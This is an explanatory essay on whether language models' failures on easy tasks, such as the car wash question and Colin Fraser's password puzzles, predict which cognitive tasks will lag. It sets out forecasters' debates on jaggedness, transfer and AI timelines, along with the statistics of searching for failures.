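# Do language models' failures on easy tasks predict which cognitive tasks will lag in future AI systems?

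## What it means for a failure to predict a lag

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. The strongest models now do research mathematics, yet they still make mistakes on questions that most adults answer without effort. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, includes a picture of coffee mugs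 with the question of how many mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

The miscounted mugs are an example of an easy-task failure, which is a wrong answer or bad action by a capable model on a task that most adults can do without training. Forecasters disagree about what such failures reveal. Some see them as signs that future systems will have gaps nobody can yet name. Others think nobody can forecast a particular weakness years ahead. Both groups often argue from the same examples, and they disagree partly because they treat several different predictions as one.

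### How developers make and test a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, they run a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, over an enormous body of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After enough repetitions the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

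The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or a person grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the answers. A reasoning model is one trained this way to work through a problem in text before it answers. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy credited most of the progress of 2025 to this kind of training.

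Researchers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share a model gets right. The questions a model gets wrong may not be the ones people find hard. A task is hard for people when it strains their memory or attention or goes beyond their schooling. Difficulty for a model depends more on how closely its training resembled the task and whether the input reaches the network in a usable form. The 23 models in *Artificial Effort* (2026) averaged 100% on addition but did poorly at counting zeros in an image. Behavioural economists have traditionally treated addition as demanding work for their volunteers, and they treat counting zeros as light work.

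Tasks that are harder for people are sometimes harder for models too. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the items that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which none of the three human judgments was correct. How hard people find a task gives some indication of how well a model will do, but how reliable that indication is depends on the kind of task.

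### Where the word "jagged" comes from

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the image of a jagged frontier to describe an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced higher-quality work than those who did not. On a task chosen to lie outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The tasks looked about equally hard, so the consultants could not tell which ones were within GPT-4's abilities.

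Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. According to O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, one of the 2023 paper's authors, pointed to the earlier phrase within three minutes, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it. Karpathy's post, *Jagged Intelligence*, added a comparison with people. He argued that people's abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood, whereas a model that solved complex mathematics problems could also rank 9.11 above 9.9. He did not think such failures were fundamental.

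Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's abilities compared with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a jaggedness index, J. For each task, the paper subtracts the human average μ from the model's score x and divides by the human standard deviation σ, so z = (x − μ)/σ. After capping extreme values of z, it defines J as the standard deviation of z across tasks. A model that beats the human average by the same number of standard deviations on every task has J = 0.

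Their worked example covers two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, scored 1.99 standard deviations above strong human contestants on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, so J was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the same baselines, and J fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and a different pair would give a different J. But the example shows that a clear weakness in one model can disappear in its successor.

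### What counts as a lag

Jaggedness describes a model at one moment. A lag is the time between AI reaching a stated human level on most cognitive tasks and reaching it on the task in question.

Suppose that forecasters set the level at that of a typical adult, list 200 tasks, and agree that 180 of them count as "most". AI reaches that level on the 180th task in June 2029. Two of the tasks are reading the time from photographs of clocks and spotting sarcasm in text messages, and models fail both in December 2026. AI reaches the adult level on sarcasm in March 2028, fifteen months before it reaches that level on most tasks, so sarcasm does not lag. It reaches the adult level on clocks in June 2031, so clocks lag by two years. This imaginary example shows that a task models fail at now will not necessarily lag.

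Twenty of the 200 tasks are late by definition, so a task picked at random has a 10% chance of lagging. Suppose AI has reached the adult level on 100 tasks by December 2026 and loses none of them. All 20 late tasks must then be among the other 100, so a task picked at random from those has a 20% chance of lagging. Failure on an easy task is informative only if it raises the chance above 20%. And because some tasks must come last, even if only by a week, a forecast of lag is not very informative unless the forecaster specifies a length, such as a year.

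### Three forecasts that debaters run together

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 11 models chose driving on a single try, and only five chose it on all ten tries. These counts differ because of reliability, which is how often a model is right on every one of several tries or close variants, rather than on at least one. A forecaster has to say which standard applies before anyone can date when AI "reaches" a level.

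In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the wider skill behind the car wash question. They wrote everyday problems with an unstated requirement and sorted the requirements into five families. The car wash question belongs to the presence constraints family, in which some object must be at the destination. Fourteen models averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and between 81.7% and 93.3% on each of the other four families. Presence constraints are a task class, meaning a group of tasks that draw on the same skill.

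A forecaster could make any of three claims based on this example. An item forecast is the claim that models will still fail this question at a later date, say in 2030. A class forecast is the claim that a named task class, here presence constraints, will lag behind others. An unnamed-gap forecast is the claim that some tasks will lag, without saying which. Three imaginary futures show how these claims differ. In each, AI reaches the adult level on most tasks in 2032, and a lag is a delay of at least a year.

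| What happens | Item forecast | Class forecast | Unnamed-gap forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models still choose walking in 2030. By the end of 2032 they match adults on presence constraints and on everything else. | True | False | False |
| Developers fix the famous question in 2027. Presence constraints reach the adult level in 2035, and nothing else is late. | False | True | True only in the barest sense |
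| Models master the question and its whole class by 2028. In 2035 they still fall short on a task that nobody had thought to list. | False | False | True |

People usually take the unnamed-gap forecast to mean that the late tasks will include some that nobody identified beforehand, which is false in the middle row. The weaker claim, that some task will lag, follows from any correct class forecast, because if a named class lags, some task lags.

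The same row contains a patch, a fix that removes a known failure without improving the skill behind it. Developers have good reason to patch a question that has publicly embarrassed them, and discussions of it can end up in training text. A famous failure is therefore a poor basis for an item forecast, and if models stop making it, that is poor evidence against a class forecast. In July 2026, five months after the car wash question spread, Li and colleagues tested ten models on a new set of problems. One asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models correctly chose driving 46% of the time. Stronger models have been released since.

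### From a failure to a forecast

Inferring from one wrong answer that a class of tasks will lag requires five claims: the failure is real, it has a cause, the cause will last, the cause affects the whole class, and performance on other tasks will improve in the meantime.

A failure is not real, and so provides no evidence about future systems, if the question is ambiguous, the official answer is wrong, or people do not find the task easy. A search for questions that models get wrong will also collect bad questions. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that had passed their test with human volunteers, and threw out 115 for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or faulty variants. The car wash question has a milder form of this problem. Of the 10,000 people in Opper's comparison, 71.5% correctly chose driving. Some of the rest may have answered carelessly or read the question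 differently. Because most people got it right, the models' failure is real, but the gap between people and models is narrower than the jokes about it implied.

Finding the cause is harder, because several causes can produce the same wrong answer. A model that makes the car wash error may not know that the car must be there to be washed, or it may weigh that requirement against the distance when the requirement should settle the matter. Li and colleagues found the second in seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. As they increased the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, the preference for walking faded along nearly the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. The need for the car moved the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. At short distances, that shift was too small to overcome the preference for walking in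 six of the seven models. The seventh chose driving, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, using 1,145 questions about plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models answered correctly 54.8% of the time. The researchers then took cases in which a model had noticed the obstacle but gone along with the plan anyway, and asked again without the distracting framing. The models often showed the relevant knowledge. This is good evidence that they had knowledge they failed to use in those cases, but weaker evidence about the many answers in which the model never mentioned the obstacle. The difference between missing and unused knowledge matters for forecasting because the two call for different remedies and may last for different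 lengths of time. If an error is only chance and the model answers correctly on the next try, a forecaster has an error rate to project rather than a weakness.

Even when the cause of a failure is known, the failure predicts a lag only if that cause persists through years of new data, larger networks and changed training methods. The weakness on visual puzzles in the jaggedness example did not last. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, below the human average of 64.2%, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%.

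It can also be hard to tell whether a cause of failure is gone. Wu and colleagues report that short added instructions closed much of the gap on their questions. But every question contains a trap, so a model that simply objected more often would also score better. Li and colleagues guarded against this by using pairs of problems that differ by a small edit, so that a hidden requirement applies in only one. They scored each model by how much more often it chose the cautious option when the requirement applied than when it did not. Of twelve planned tests of added instructions, only one showed an improvement that remained significant after statistical correction, and that improvement was small.

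Even if the cause of a failure lasts, it may affect fewer tasks than a forecaster supposes. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* was once a grand challenge for language software because its clues wrap a factual question in wordplay. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) reports that general models can now routinely interpret oddly worded clues, but that the symbol manipulation some clues require remains a narrow frontier. A forecast that "*Jeopardy!* clues" would lag would therefore have grouped together two skills that progressed differently. It is also a mistake to infer a weakness across a class of tasks from one item. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted its failure on close variants. If a weakness does not extend to a class, it supports at most a forecast about the individual item.

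The last claim concerns all the other tasks, and debaters tend to leave it out. A task lags only if AI reaches the human level on other tasks first. Suppose the habit of letting a salient detail outweigh an unstated requirement also causes errors in legal advice, project planning and laboratory work. AI would then be slow to reach the human level on most tasks, and the car wash class would be delayed along with the rest rather than lag behind them. For a failure to predict a lag, its cause must hold back a whole class of tasks without holding back most others. One candidate for such a cause comes from Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning takes computers little computation compared with perception.

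Even a forecaster who is fairly confident of every claim should be much less confident of the conclusion. If each claim has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. In the imaginary list of 200 tasks, that is higher than the 20% chance that any unsolved task has of lagging, but the forecast is still more likely to be wrong than right. An item forecast requires only that the failure is real and that its cause lasts until the stated date without a patch. An unnamed-gap forecast doesn't require the observed failure to last, because its defenders treat the failure as a symptom of how unevenly training produces abilities and expect the late tasks to turn up elsewhere.

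## The argument that failures on easy tasks point to unforeseen gaps

In 2023, several people reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close to useless at tic-tac-toe. This surprised Ege Erdil, a forecaster then at the research group Epoch AI, because GPT-4's training text may well have contained a complete solution to the game. Erdil raised the failure in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue that Habryka published in November 2023. The other two forecasters in the dialogue were Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI.

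One participant suspected that models failed because they receive a written board as a single line of characters, and thought they might do better with a picture. Someone on social media had reported that the version of GPT-4 with vision failed too, but the participant who passed this on had not checked. Erdil called the example anecdotal and based little of the argument on the game itself. Erdil expected the AI of the early 2030s to be very good at some things and to fail bizarrely at others, and worried about "other things of a similar nature" once companies tried to replace workers throughout the economy.

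A few hidden gaps could matter a great deal when forecasting when AI could replace workers, because a job combines many skills. Suppose a job requires 50 skills and AI has a 99% chance of having each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it has all 50 is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. If AI lacked a skill, an employer could still give that part of the job to a person, but then AI would not have replaced the worker. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their median dates, by which each thought AI was as likely as not to be able to do this, were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively.

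### Two puzzles about a password

Erdil gave more detailed examples in the podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, which Epoch released on 28 March 2025. He compared forecasts with Matthew Barnett, then also at Epoch, who expected AI capable of driving very rapid economic growth within about 10 to 15 years. Erdil described two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who posts about the limitations of language models. In both, the model types commands to list and read files, and each command costs it a dollar of play money.

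In one puzzle, the files are numbered in order. One contains a password and the rest are empty. The model learns that if it opens a file and finds it empty, every file with a smaller number is empty too. It should find the password and keep as much money as possible.

The rule implies that the password is in the last file. If it were in any other file, the last file would be empty, and by the rule so would every file with a smaller number. No file would then contain the password, which contradicts the statement that one does. A player can therefore get the password with one $1 look.

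A player who misses this can still use the rule to narrow the search. With ten files, opening file 5, then 8, then 9, then 10 finds the password for $4. Opening files at random without repeats costs $5.50 on average. According to Erdil, even reasoning models opened files at random until they happened on the last one.

In the other puzzle, the password is in one of ten files, chosen at random. Each look costs $1, and finding the password pays $3. The password is equally likely to turn up on any look from the first to the tenth, so a search that continues until it succeeds takes (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 looks on average. The player spends an average of $5.50 to win $3, a loss of $2.50.

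Stopping early does not rescue the player. Until the password turns up, each look reveals only that one more file is empty, so any stopping rule amounts to choosing a maximum number of looks, m. The chance of success within m looks is m/10, so the average prize is 3m/10 dollars. The player makes look number j only if the first j − 1 files were empty, which has probability (11 − j)/10. Adding up these probabilities from j = 1 to j = m gives an average of m(21 − m)/20 looks. The average result in dollars is

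3m/10 − m(21 − m)/20 = m(m − 15)/20,

which is negative for every m from 1 to 10.

| Maximum looks | Average cost | Average prize | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.30 | −$0.70 |
| 3 | $2.70 | $0.90 | −$1.80 |
| 5 | $4.00 | $1.50 | −$2.50 |
| 7 | $4.90 | $2.10 | −$2.80 |
| 10 | $5.50 | $3.00 | −$2.50 |

Choosing m at random only averages these losses, so the best choice is not to play. Erdil said that models usually started opening files anyway and lost money.

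This evidence is thin. Erdil was retelling Fraser's puzzles in conversation, was unsure whether there were ten or sixteen numbered files, and gave no success rates for models or people. Many adults might open a file or two for a chance at $3, so the paid search may not be an easy task in the sense used here. Training may also explain the models' behaviour. Developers train models to carry out tasks, so a model given a set of commands and a prize may treat the search as its task. Nobody appears to have published results for either puzzle on models later than those of early 2025, so the failures may since have disappeared.

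Barnett thought AI was not more useful mainly because models lost track of basic details over a few hours of conversation. Fraser's puzzles did help Erdil respond to this explanation, because they take only a few steps and a better memory would not obviously help. Erdil concluded that models also lacked common sense, agency and the ability to carry out plans. But Erdil allowed that a model might solve the same problem if someone presented it as a puzzle in the right way. The failure would then be another case of a model not using what it knows, as in the car wash question.

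### What the argument assumes

Erdil disagreed with the common description of models as toddlers in 2019, then high-school students, and later doctoral students. Models stop failing the old puzzles, but critics find new ones that are no more advanced from a person's point of view. If the new puzzles stay equally easy for people, a forecaster can't use the number solved to estimate when models will pass the level of a typical adult, as would be possible if the puzzles that defeated models became steadily harder.

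Barnett thought this understated the progress. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, models went within about a year from scoring little better than chance to outscoring the graduate students who had set the human baseline. Barnett expected that within a few years models would master the general class of problems that Fraser's puzzles came from, and did not believe that developers were only patching narrow problems. Erdil thought mastery would take longer.

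Barnett also objected that critics search through many tasks and report the one a model gets wrong. This is a serious problem for the premise. Suppose critics try 10,000 easy puzzles on each new model. A model that fails 20% of them provides 2,000 examples. A successor that fails 1% still provides 100, enough to publish a new one every week for almost two years. Someone who sees only the weekly example could not tell that the failure rate had fallen by a factor of 20.

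Erdil accepted that critics search for failures, but thought they were trying to explain something real. A person with a model's knowledge would be far more useful than the model was, so something had to be missing. Erdil argued that people have trouble saying what is missing because they are used to testing abilities that vary from person to person. A job interview, for example, rarely checks whether the applicant can tell that a door leads to the wrong room. This is a good reason to think that common tests miss important abilities, but it doesn't show how many such abilities there are or how long models will lack them.

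The next premise concerns transfer, in which training on some tasks improves a model's performance on others it was not trained on. Erdil said that in about five years models had gone from worse than nearly all human programmers to among the best in programming competitions, and that their mathematics had improved just as much. Their ability to act on a plan had improved much less. Anthropic's Claude had read many walkthroughs of the video game *Pokémon Red* and could probably have told a stuck player what to do, but when it played the game itself, it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Models that went through the wrong door in such games often concluded that the game was broken, instead of realising their mistake.

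Erdil thought reasoning models were best at combining facts they already knew. One of them had solved a difficult research-level problem largely because it knew obscure results that few people would, although it was not especially good at proving the individual steps. Erdil added that no model had yet come up with an interesting new mathematical definition, and took this as a sign that training models to solve problems did not transfer to having original ideas. Erdil made these remarks nearly twenty months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so they are weak evidence of what models can do in mathematics now, but the comparison between mathematics and everyday action does not depend on them.

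Barnett agreed that transfer was central to their disagreement but judged its record more favourably. Before language models existed, Barnett would not have expected a system trained on text to hold detailed conversations about arguments it had probably never seen. Barnett also suggested getting around weak transfer by recording people at work, training a model on the recordings until it sometimes succeeds, and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Erdil called this probably the most promising approach and put the chance above 80% that a trillion tokens (short fragments of text) recording how models make and follow plans would be enough to supply what was missing. But nobody had the data or knew how much it would cost to produce. On this account, the missing ability may require the right training data rather than a new kind of machine, and how long it lags depends largely on how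 hard that data is to make.

In 2023, Cotra took a position between the two. Like Erdil, Cotra doubted that AI would soon match people at applying old skills to very different situations. But Cotra thought developers could train AI directly for the work they most wanted, such as AI research, much as evolution gave bears an instinct for catching salmon. Cotra thought this might leave "a bunch of awkward gaps" and so found Erdil's expected future plausible, but gave only a 15% chance that progress would be that slow or slower. If Cotra is right, weak transfer makes gaps likely without slowing the parts of AI development that matter most.

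Erdil also argued that there was no clear trend to extrapolate. Nobody had a trusted measure of agency or common sense that was rising quickly, and Erdil would have forecast a shorter timeline if one had existed. Barnett proposed a rougher trend, in which AI masters whole domains one after another. It mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four domains remained, AI might be 10 to 15 years from doing everything.

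Erdil answered that developers had increased the computing power used for training by about nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion, while AI became competent in those three domains, or about three orders of magnitude per domain. Erdil expected a little more than three further orders of magnitude by 2030, enough for about one more domain, and guessed that it would not be agency. This reply also relies on a trend. It implies that progress will slow when computing power grows more slowly, but Erdil gives no reason to think that the remaining domains will each require as much additional computing power as the earlier ones.

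In a later comment on the dialogue in Habryka, Kokotajlo challenged the premise by citing the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It was then about 40 minutes and had been doubling roughly every 200 days. At that rate it would pass eight hours in about two years. Kokotajlo allowed about four years before AI could do a day's research or coding as well as a professional, partly because that is a higher standard than completing a task in half of attempts.

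Models are also improving at more ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of workers' evaluations of how well models did tasks from the labour market. On text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends persist, by 2030 the best models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. The claim that there is nothing to extrapolate is therefore too strong. But these are text-based tasks that somebody thought to list, and an average can rise while one necessary skill stays poor, so a narrower version of the claim still holds.

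Erdil's remaining premise is that people have repeatedly believed AI would transform the economy once it could do a few particular things, only to notice other missing abilities once it could do them. One of his examples was Yann LeCun's common-sense questions about moving objects. Barnett recalled an older idea that some tasks were "AI-complete", meaning that a system able to solve one of them could solve everything, and agreed that it had not proved very useful. Erdil argued that this pattern occurs because people pay little attention to an ability while AI is also bad at everything around it, and notice it only when it is what holds AI back.

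This premise gives the strongest support for the claim that some gaps are unforeseen rather than merely unsolved, because if past lists of missing abilities were too short, the current list probably is too. Barnett replied that AI's economic effects might stay small until it had every necessary ability and then grow suddenly, so small effects so far did not show that many abilities were missing. Erdil accepted that nobody should simply extrapolate the economic effects. Past lists could have been too short even if the full list is not long, and a single unlisted ability would make the current list incomplete.

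### How Erdil reached 40 years, and later 30

The failures alone do not give a number of years. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil started from a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that forecasts AI progress mainly from growth in computing power. Erdil put the chance at 50% that, 30 years later, the model would turn out to have captured all or most of what mattered. In that case, Erdil's forecast would roughly match Cotra's. If the model was importantly wrong, Erdil saw no other clear route to such AI and assumed the long delays appropriate for a technology that is possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

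The following made-up figures show how this can lead to 40 years. Suppose Cotra's forecast implies an 85% chance that AI can do the remote jobs within 40 years, while the pessimistic case implies 15%. Weighting them equally gives a 50% chance, so the median is 40 years. If the pessimistic case implied 35%, the combined chance would be 60% and the median would come sooner. The median therefore depends heavily on the pessimistic case, for which Erdil had no model. Erdil described the median as betting odds based on intuition. The odds were also very spread out, with a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175.

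Bizarre failures made Erdil doubt that much larger training runs would be enough to replace people at most work. This doubt reflected a broader one, that forecasters were plausibly overlooking something important, even though "any specific thing we can name is unlikely to be what we're missing". That view is reasonable if the list of possible problems is long, because each can be improbable while the chance that at least one is real remains high.

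Kokotajlo disputed that such problems imply decades of delay, asking, "Why 30 years and not 300? Indeed, why not 3?" He agreed that current systems had the deficiencies Erdil described, but expected them to diminish rapidly over the next few years. He also did not consider them strong obstacles. He argued that AI with poor judgement about which research to pursue could still speed up research by doing the engineering, and that a large group of AI agents could make progress despite errors if it noticed them and recovered. Erdil replied that 300 years of progress in hardware and software would very probably be enough, but did not show how he derived his own estimate.

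By early 2025, Erdil had shortened the median estimate for AI able to do any remote job from 40 years to about 30, mainly because of revenue. In 2023, Erdil had imagined a leading AI company earning perhaps $30 billion a year after ten years. By the time of the podcast with Barnett, Erdil found OpenAI's internal forecast of $100 billion by 2029 believable. Progress in mathematics had also been faster than Erdil expected, but this mattered less. In a comment added to *AI Timelines*, Erdil reported the same change and said it was not larger because progress on agency and on keeping track of long contexts remained "fairly 'on trend'". This is slightly at odds with the claim that there was no trend to extrapolate, but Erdil seems to have meant that progress was about as slow as expected.

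Barnett asked why Erdil did not "update all the way". If a forecaster can predict that the next revision will be towards an earlier date, the current forecast should already be earlier. Erdil replied that there had been too few revisions to show a bias. Within a month, Erdil revised the forecast again, writing in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that the median for full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. Erdil's median had moved from the mid-2060s to around 2055, and then to around 2045. The wording of the question varied a little, but not enough to explain changes this large.

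Failures on easy puzzles also play almost no part in the 20-year figure, so someone could reject everything Erdil inferred from tic-tac-toe and still arrive at the same number. Erdil estimated that AI doing all the world's remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and gave full automation within ten years only about a 30% chance. As a second guide, Erdil estimated that in 20 years the world could afford about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

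Kokotajlo's forecast has also moved, but in the other direction. In November 2023, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of nearly all remote jobs was four years away, in late 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That median had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in a few months, but it was still later than the 2023 forecast for nearly all remote jobs. Some of the deficiencies that Kokotajlo expected to disappear quickly seem to have lasted longer than expected, though the two forecasts are for different milestones.

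### Which kind of forecast the argument supports

Erdil's argument does not support forecasts about individual puzzles, because Erdil expected developers to deal with such puzzles once critics had publicised them. If a current model solved both of Fraser's puzzles on every try, Erdil could fairly reply that this was expected. This also makes the argument hard to test with famous failures, since whether a model solves them is weak evidence either way.

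Erdil named agency, common sense and carrying out plans as abilities that were improving slowly, which is close to a forecast that one class of tasks will lag. But nearly every job requires these abilities, so a lack of them would delay most tasks together rather than just one class. Erdil had an evolutionary reason for expecting ordinary abilities to be hard for AI, but declined to predict with any confidence which would come next, saying it might be long contexts, understanding images or something else.

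The argument mainly supports a forecast that future AI will have gaps, without identifying them, and how much support it gives depends on how strong the forecast is. Barnett readily agreed that AI would still be "dumb" at something in a few years. Erdil called that "such a weak claim", because a person who is bad at one thing can usually still do a job. The stronger forecast is that AI will match people on most tasks, but gaps that nobody listed will keep it from replacing them at work. The tic-tac-toe failure matters to this forecast mainly because it surprised people who followed AI closely. They were wrong about GPT-4's ability on at least one easy task, so they were probably wrong about others.

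We cannot tell from a collection of surprising failures how many others there are. Suppose forecasters chose 100 ordinary work tasks at random, predicted that a model would manage all of them, and found that it failed four. They could then expect about 40 unforeseen failures among 1,000 similar tasks. Fraser was looking for failures, and the people who reported on tic-tac-toe had noticed one, so neither example provides such a rate. Kokotajlo's question about three years or 300 is even harder to answer, because in November 2023 a gap that developers would close in two months could have produced the same lost game of tic-tac-toe as one that would last twenty years.

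## The argument that particular weaknesses cannot be forecast years ahead

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), an essay published by Epoch, Erdil also argues against judging future AI by what present AI gets wrong. Erdil compares two ways of forecasting. One is to extrapolate from what AI does now and how quickly it has improved. The other is to estimate how hard a task is from the computing power, data and feedback that a system needs to learn it. Erdil thinks extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. For tasks that AI can't do, or does very poorly, Erdil prefers to estimate the difficulty, because there is little past progress to extrapolate from.

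The essay and Barnett's objections in the podcast together make up most of the case against forecasting which classes of tasks will lag. Training methods change, critics report failures but not successes, and developers fix the failures that critics publish. Models may always have some weaknesses, but not necessarily the same ones.

### Forecasts that described the AI of their day

A list of weaknesses describes systems built in a particular way, and it can go out of date when developers start building them differently. Erdil's earliest example is from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford say that what computers can do ultimately depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. Over the next decade, neural networks learned many tasks for which nobody could have written the rules.

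From 2012 to 2019, the dominant method was supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples labelled with the right answer. The method suits prediction, and the economics book *Prediction Machines* forecast that AI would make prediction cheap. Erdil thinks the method's dominance led people to imagine future AI as a better version of existing systems, shortly before systems that write and draw arrived. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

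Erdil's two examples from economics are weaker than they look. Frey and Osborne went on to argue that machine learning was already lifting the limit in the quoted passage. They pointed out that in 2003 other economists had described driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as tasks that most adults found easy but that did not follow explicit rules. Ten years later, engineers could automate many related tasks. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) stand by the description they gave in *Prediction Machines*. Language models do work by prediction, but a description that fits both a fraud detector and a program that writes essays is little help in working out which tasks will lag.

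Frey and Osborne's own predictions are a fairer test. They named three classes of work that computers were unlikely to take over in "the next decade or two": complex perception and manipulation, creative work, and work that depends on social intelligence. They argued that programmers could not state what makes an idea valuable precisely enough to encode it, and that nobody could write down all the common sense that people use in conversation.

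Language models avoided both obstacles by learning from human writing. When Frey and Osborne reviewed their forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they concluded that AI could now potentially handle many social tasks that people do remotely, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still expected people to do better at face-to-face relationships and conceptual leaps, and they considered perception and manipulation about as safe from automation as in 2013. The forecast about perception and manipulation had therefore held for ten years, but it concerns largely physical work, so it is weaker evidence about cognitive tasks. The forecasts about social and creative work had partly failed because the obstacles came from a method that required programmers to spell out what they wanted.

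The 2023 review contains a similar forecast. Frey and Osborne suggested that language models might already be near their upper limit, and expected their bottlenecks to persist "in the absence of major breakthroughs". Developers have since made large gains with reinforcement learning. Someone could call that a breakthrough and argue that the forecast never applied. With that condition, the forecast amounts to little more than a claim that current methods will keep their current weaknesses.

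A list that is too short can also distort a forecast of AI's economic effects. Erdil criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which starts from the finding that about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models. Employers could profitably automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If automation cuts the cost of these tasks by 15%, productivity on them rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Total output then rises by 0.046 × 17.6%, or about 0.8%, over ten years. Erdil finds this reasonable for slightly better language models but not for the AI that exists ten years later. If AI could profitably do 30% of tasks, the same calculation would give about 5%.

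Erdil's distinction between the two methods limits this criticism. Models got the question about new tyres right almost half the time, so they already had some competence at it. Under Erdil's rule, a forecaster may extrapolate from a series of such scores, at least for a few years. The case against extrapolation is strongest for tasks on which every model scores near zero and for forecasts a decade or more ahead.

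### What a search for failures finds

Barnett's complaint that critics search through many tasks applies to classes of tasks as well as to single puzzles. Suppose critics write 20 questions in each of 50 classes, and a model has a 10% chance of failing each question. The chance that it fails five or more of the 20 in a given class is 4.3%. The chance that this happens in none of the 50 classes is 0.957 to the 50th power, or about 11%. So the model has about an 89% chance of failing at least 25% of the questions in one or more classes, even though no class is harder than any other.

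Critics who then publish the worst class will seem to have found a weakness. If they test the next model on 20 new questions from that class, they should expect it to get two wrong, even if it is no better than the old one. The weakness will seem to have vanished, and people may credit the developers with fixing it.

New questions can also confirm that a weakness is real. The car wash failure held up, because models also struggled with the new presence constraints that Li and colleagues wrote. A critic's search can therefore suggest a class of questions to test, but measuring how weak models are at it requires questions written after the search.

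Searching for failures makes them look more common than they are, but average scores can make them look too rare. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons represent questions the model can answer correctly. Between pylons, the model estimates an answer from the nearest ones, so its errors tend to be largest in the middle of a wide gap. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance over the 8-metre gaps, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A test that counts each gap once therefore understates the errors users encounter.

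Doubling the number of pylons cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. Errors shrink everywhere, but people still spend 80% of the crossing over the wider gaps. Gans suggests this explains how benchmark scores can rise while surprising failures continue.

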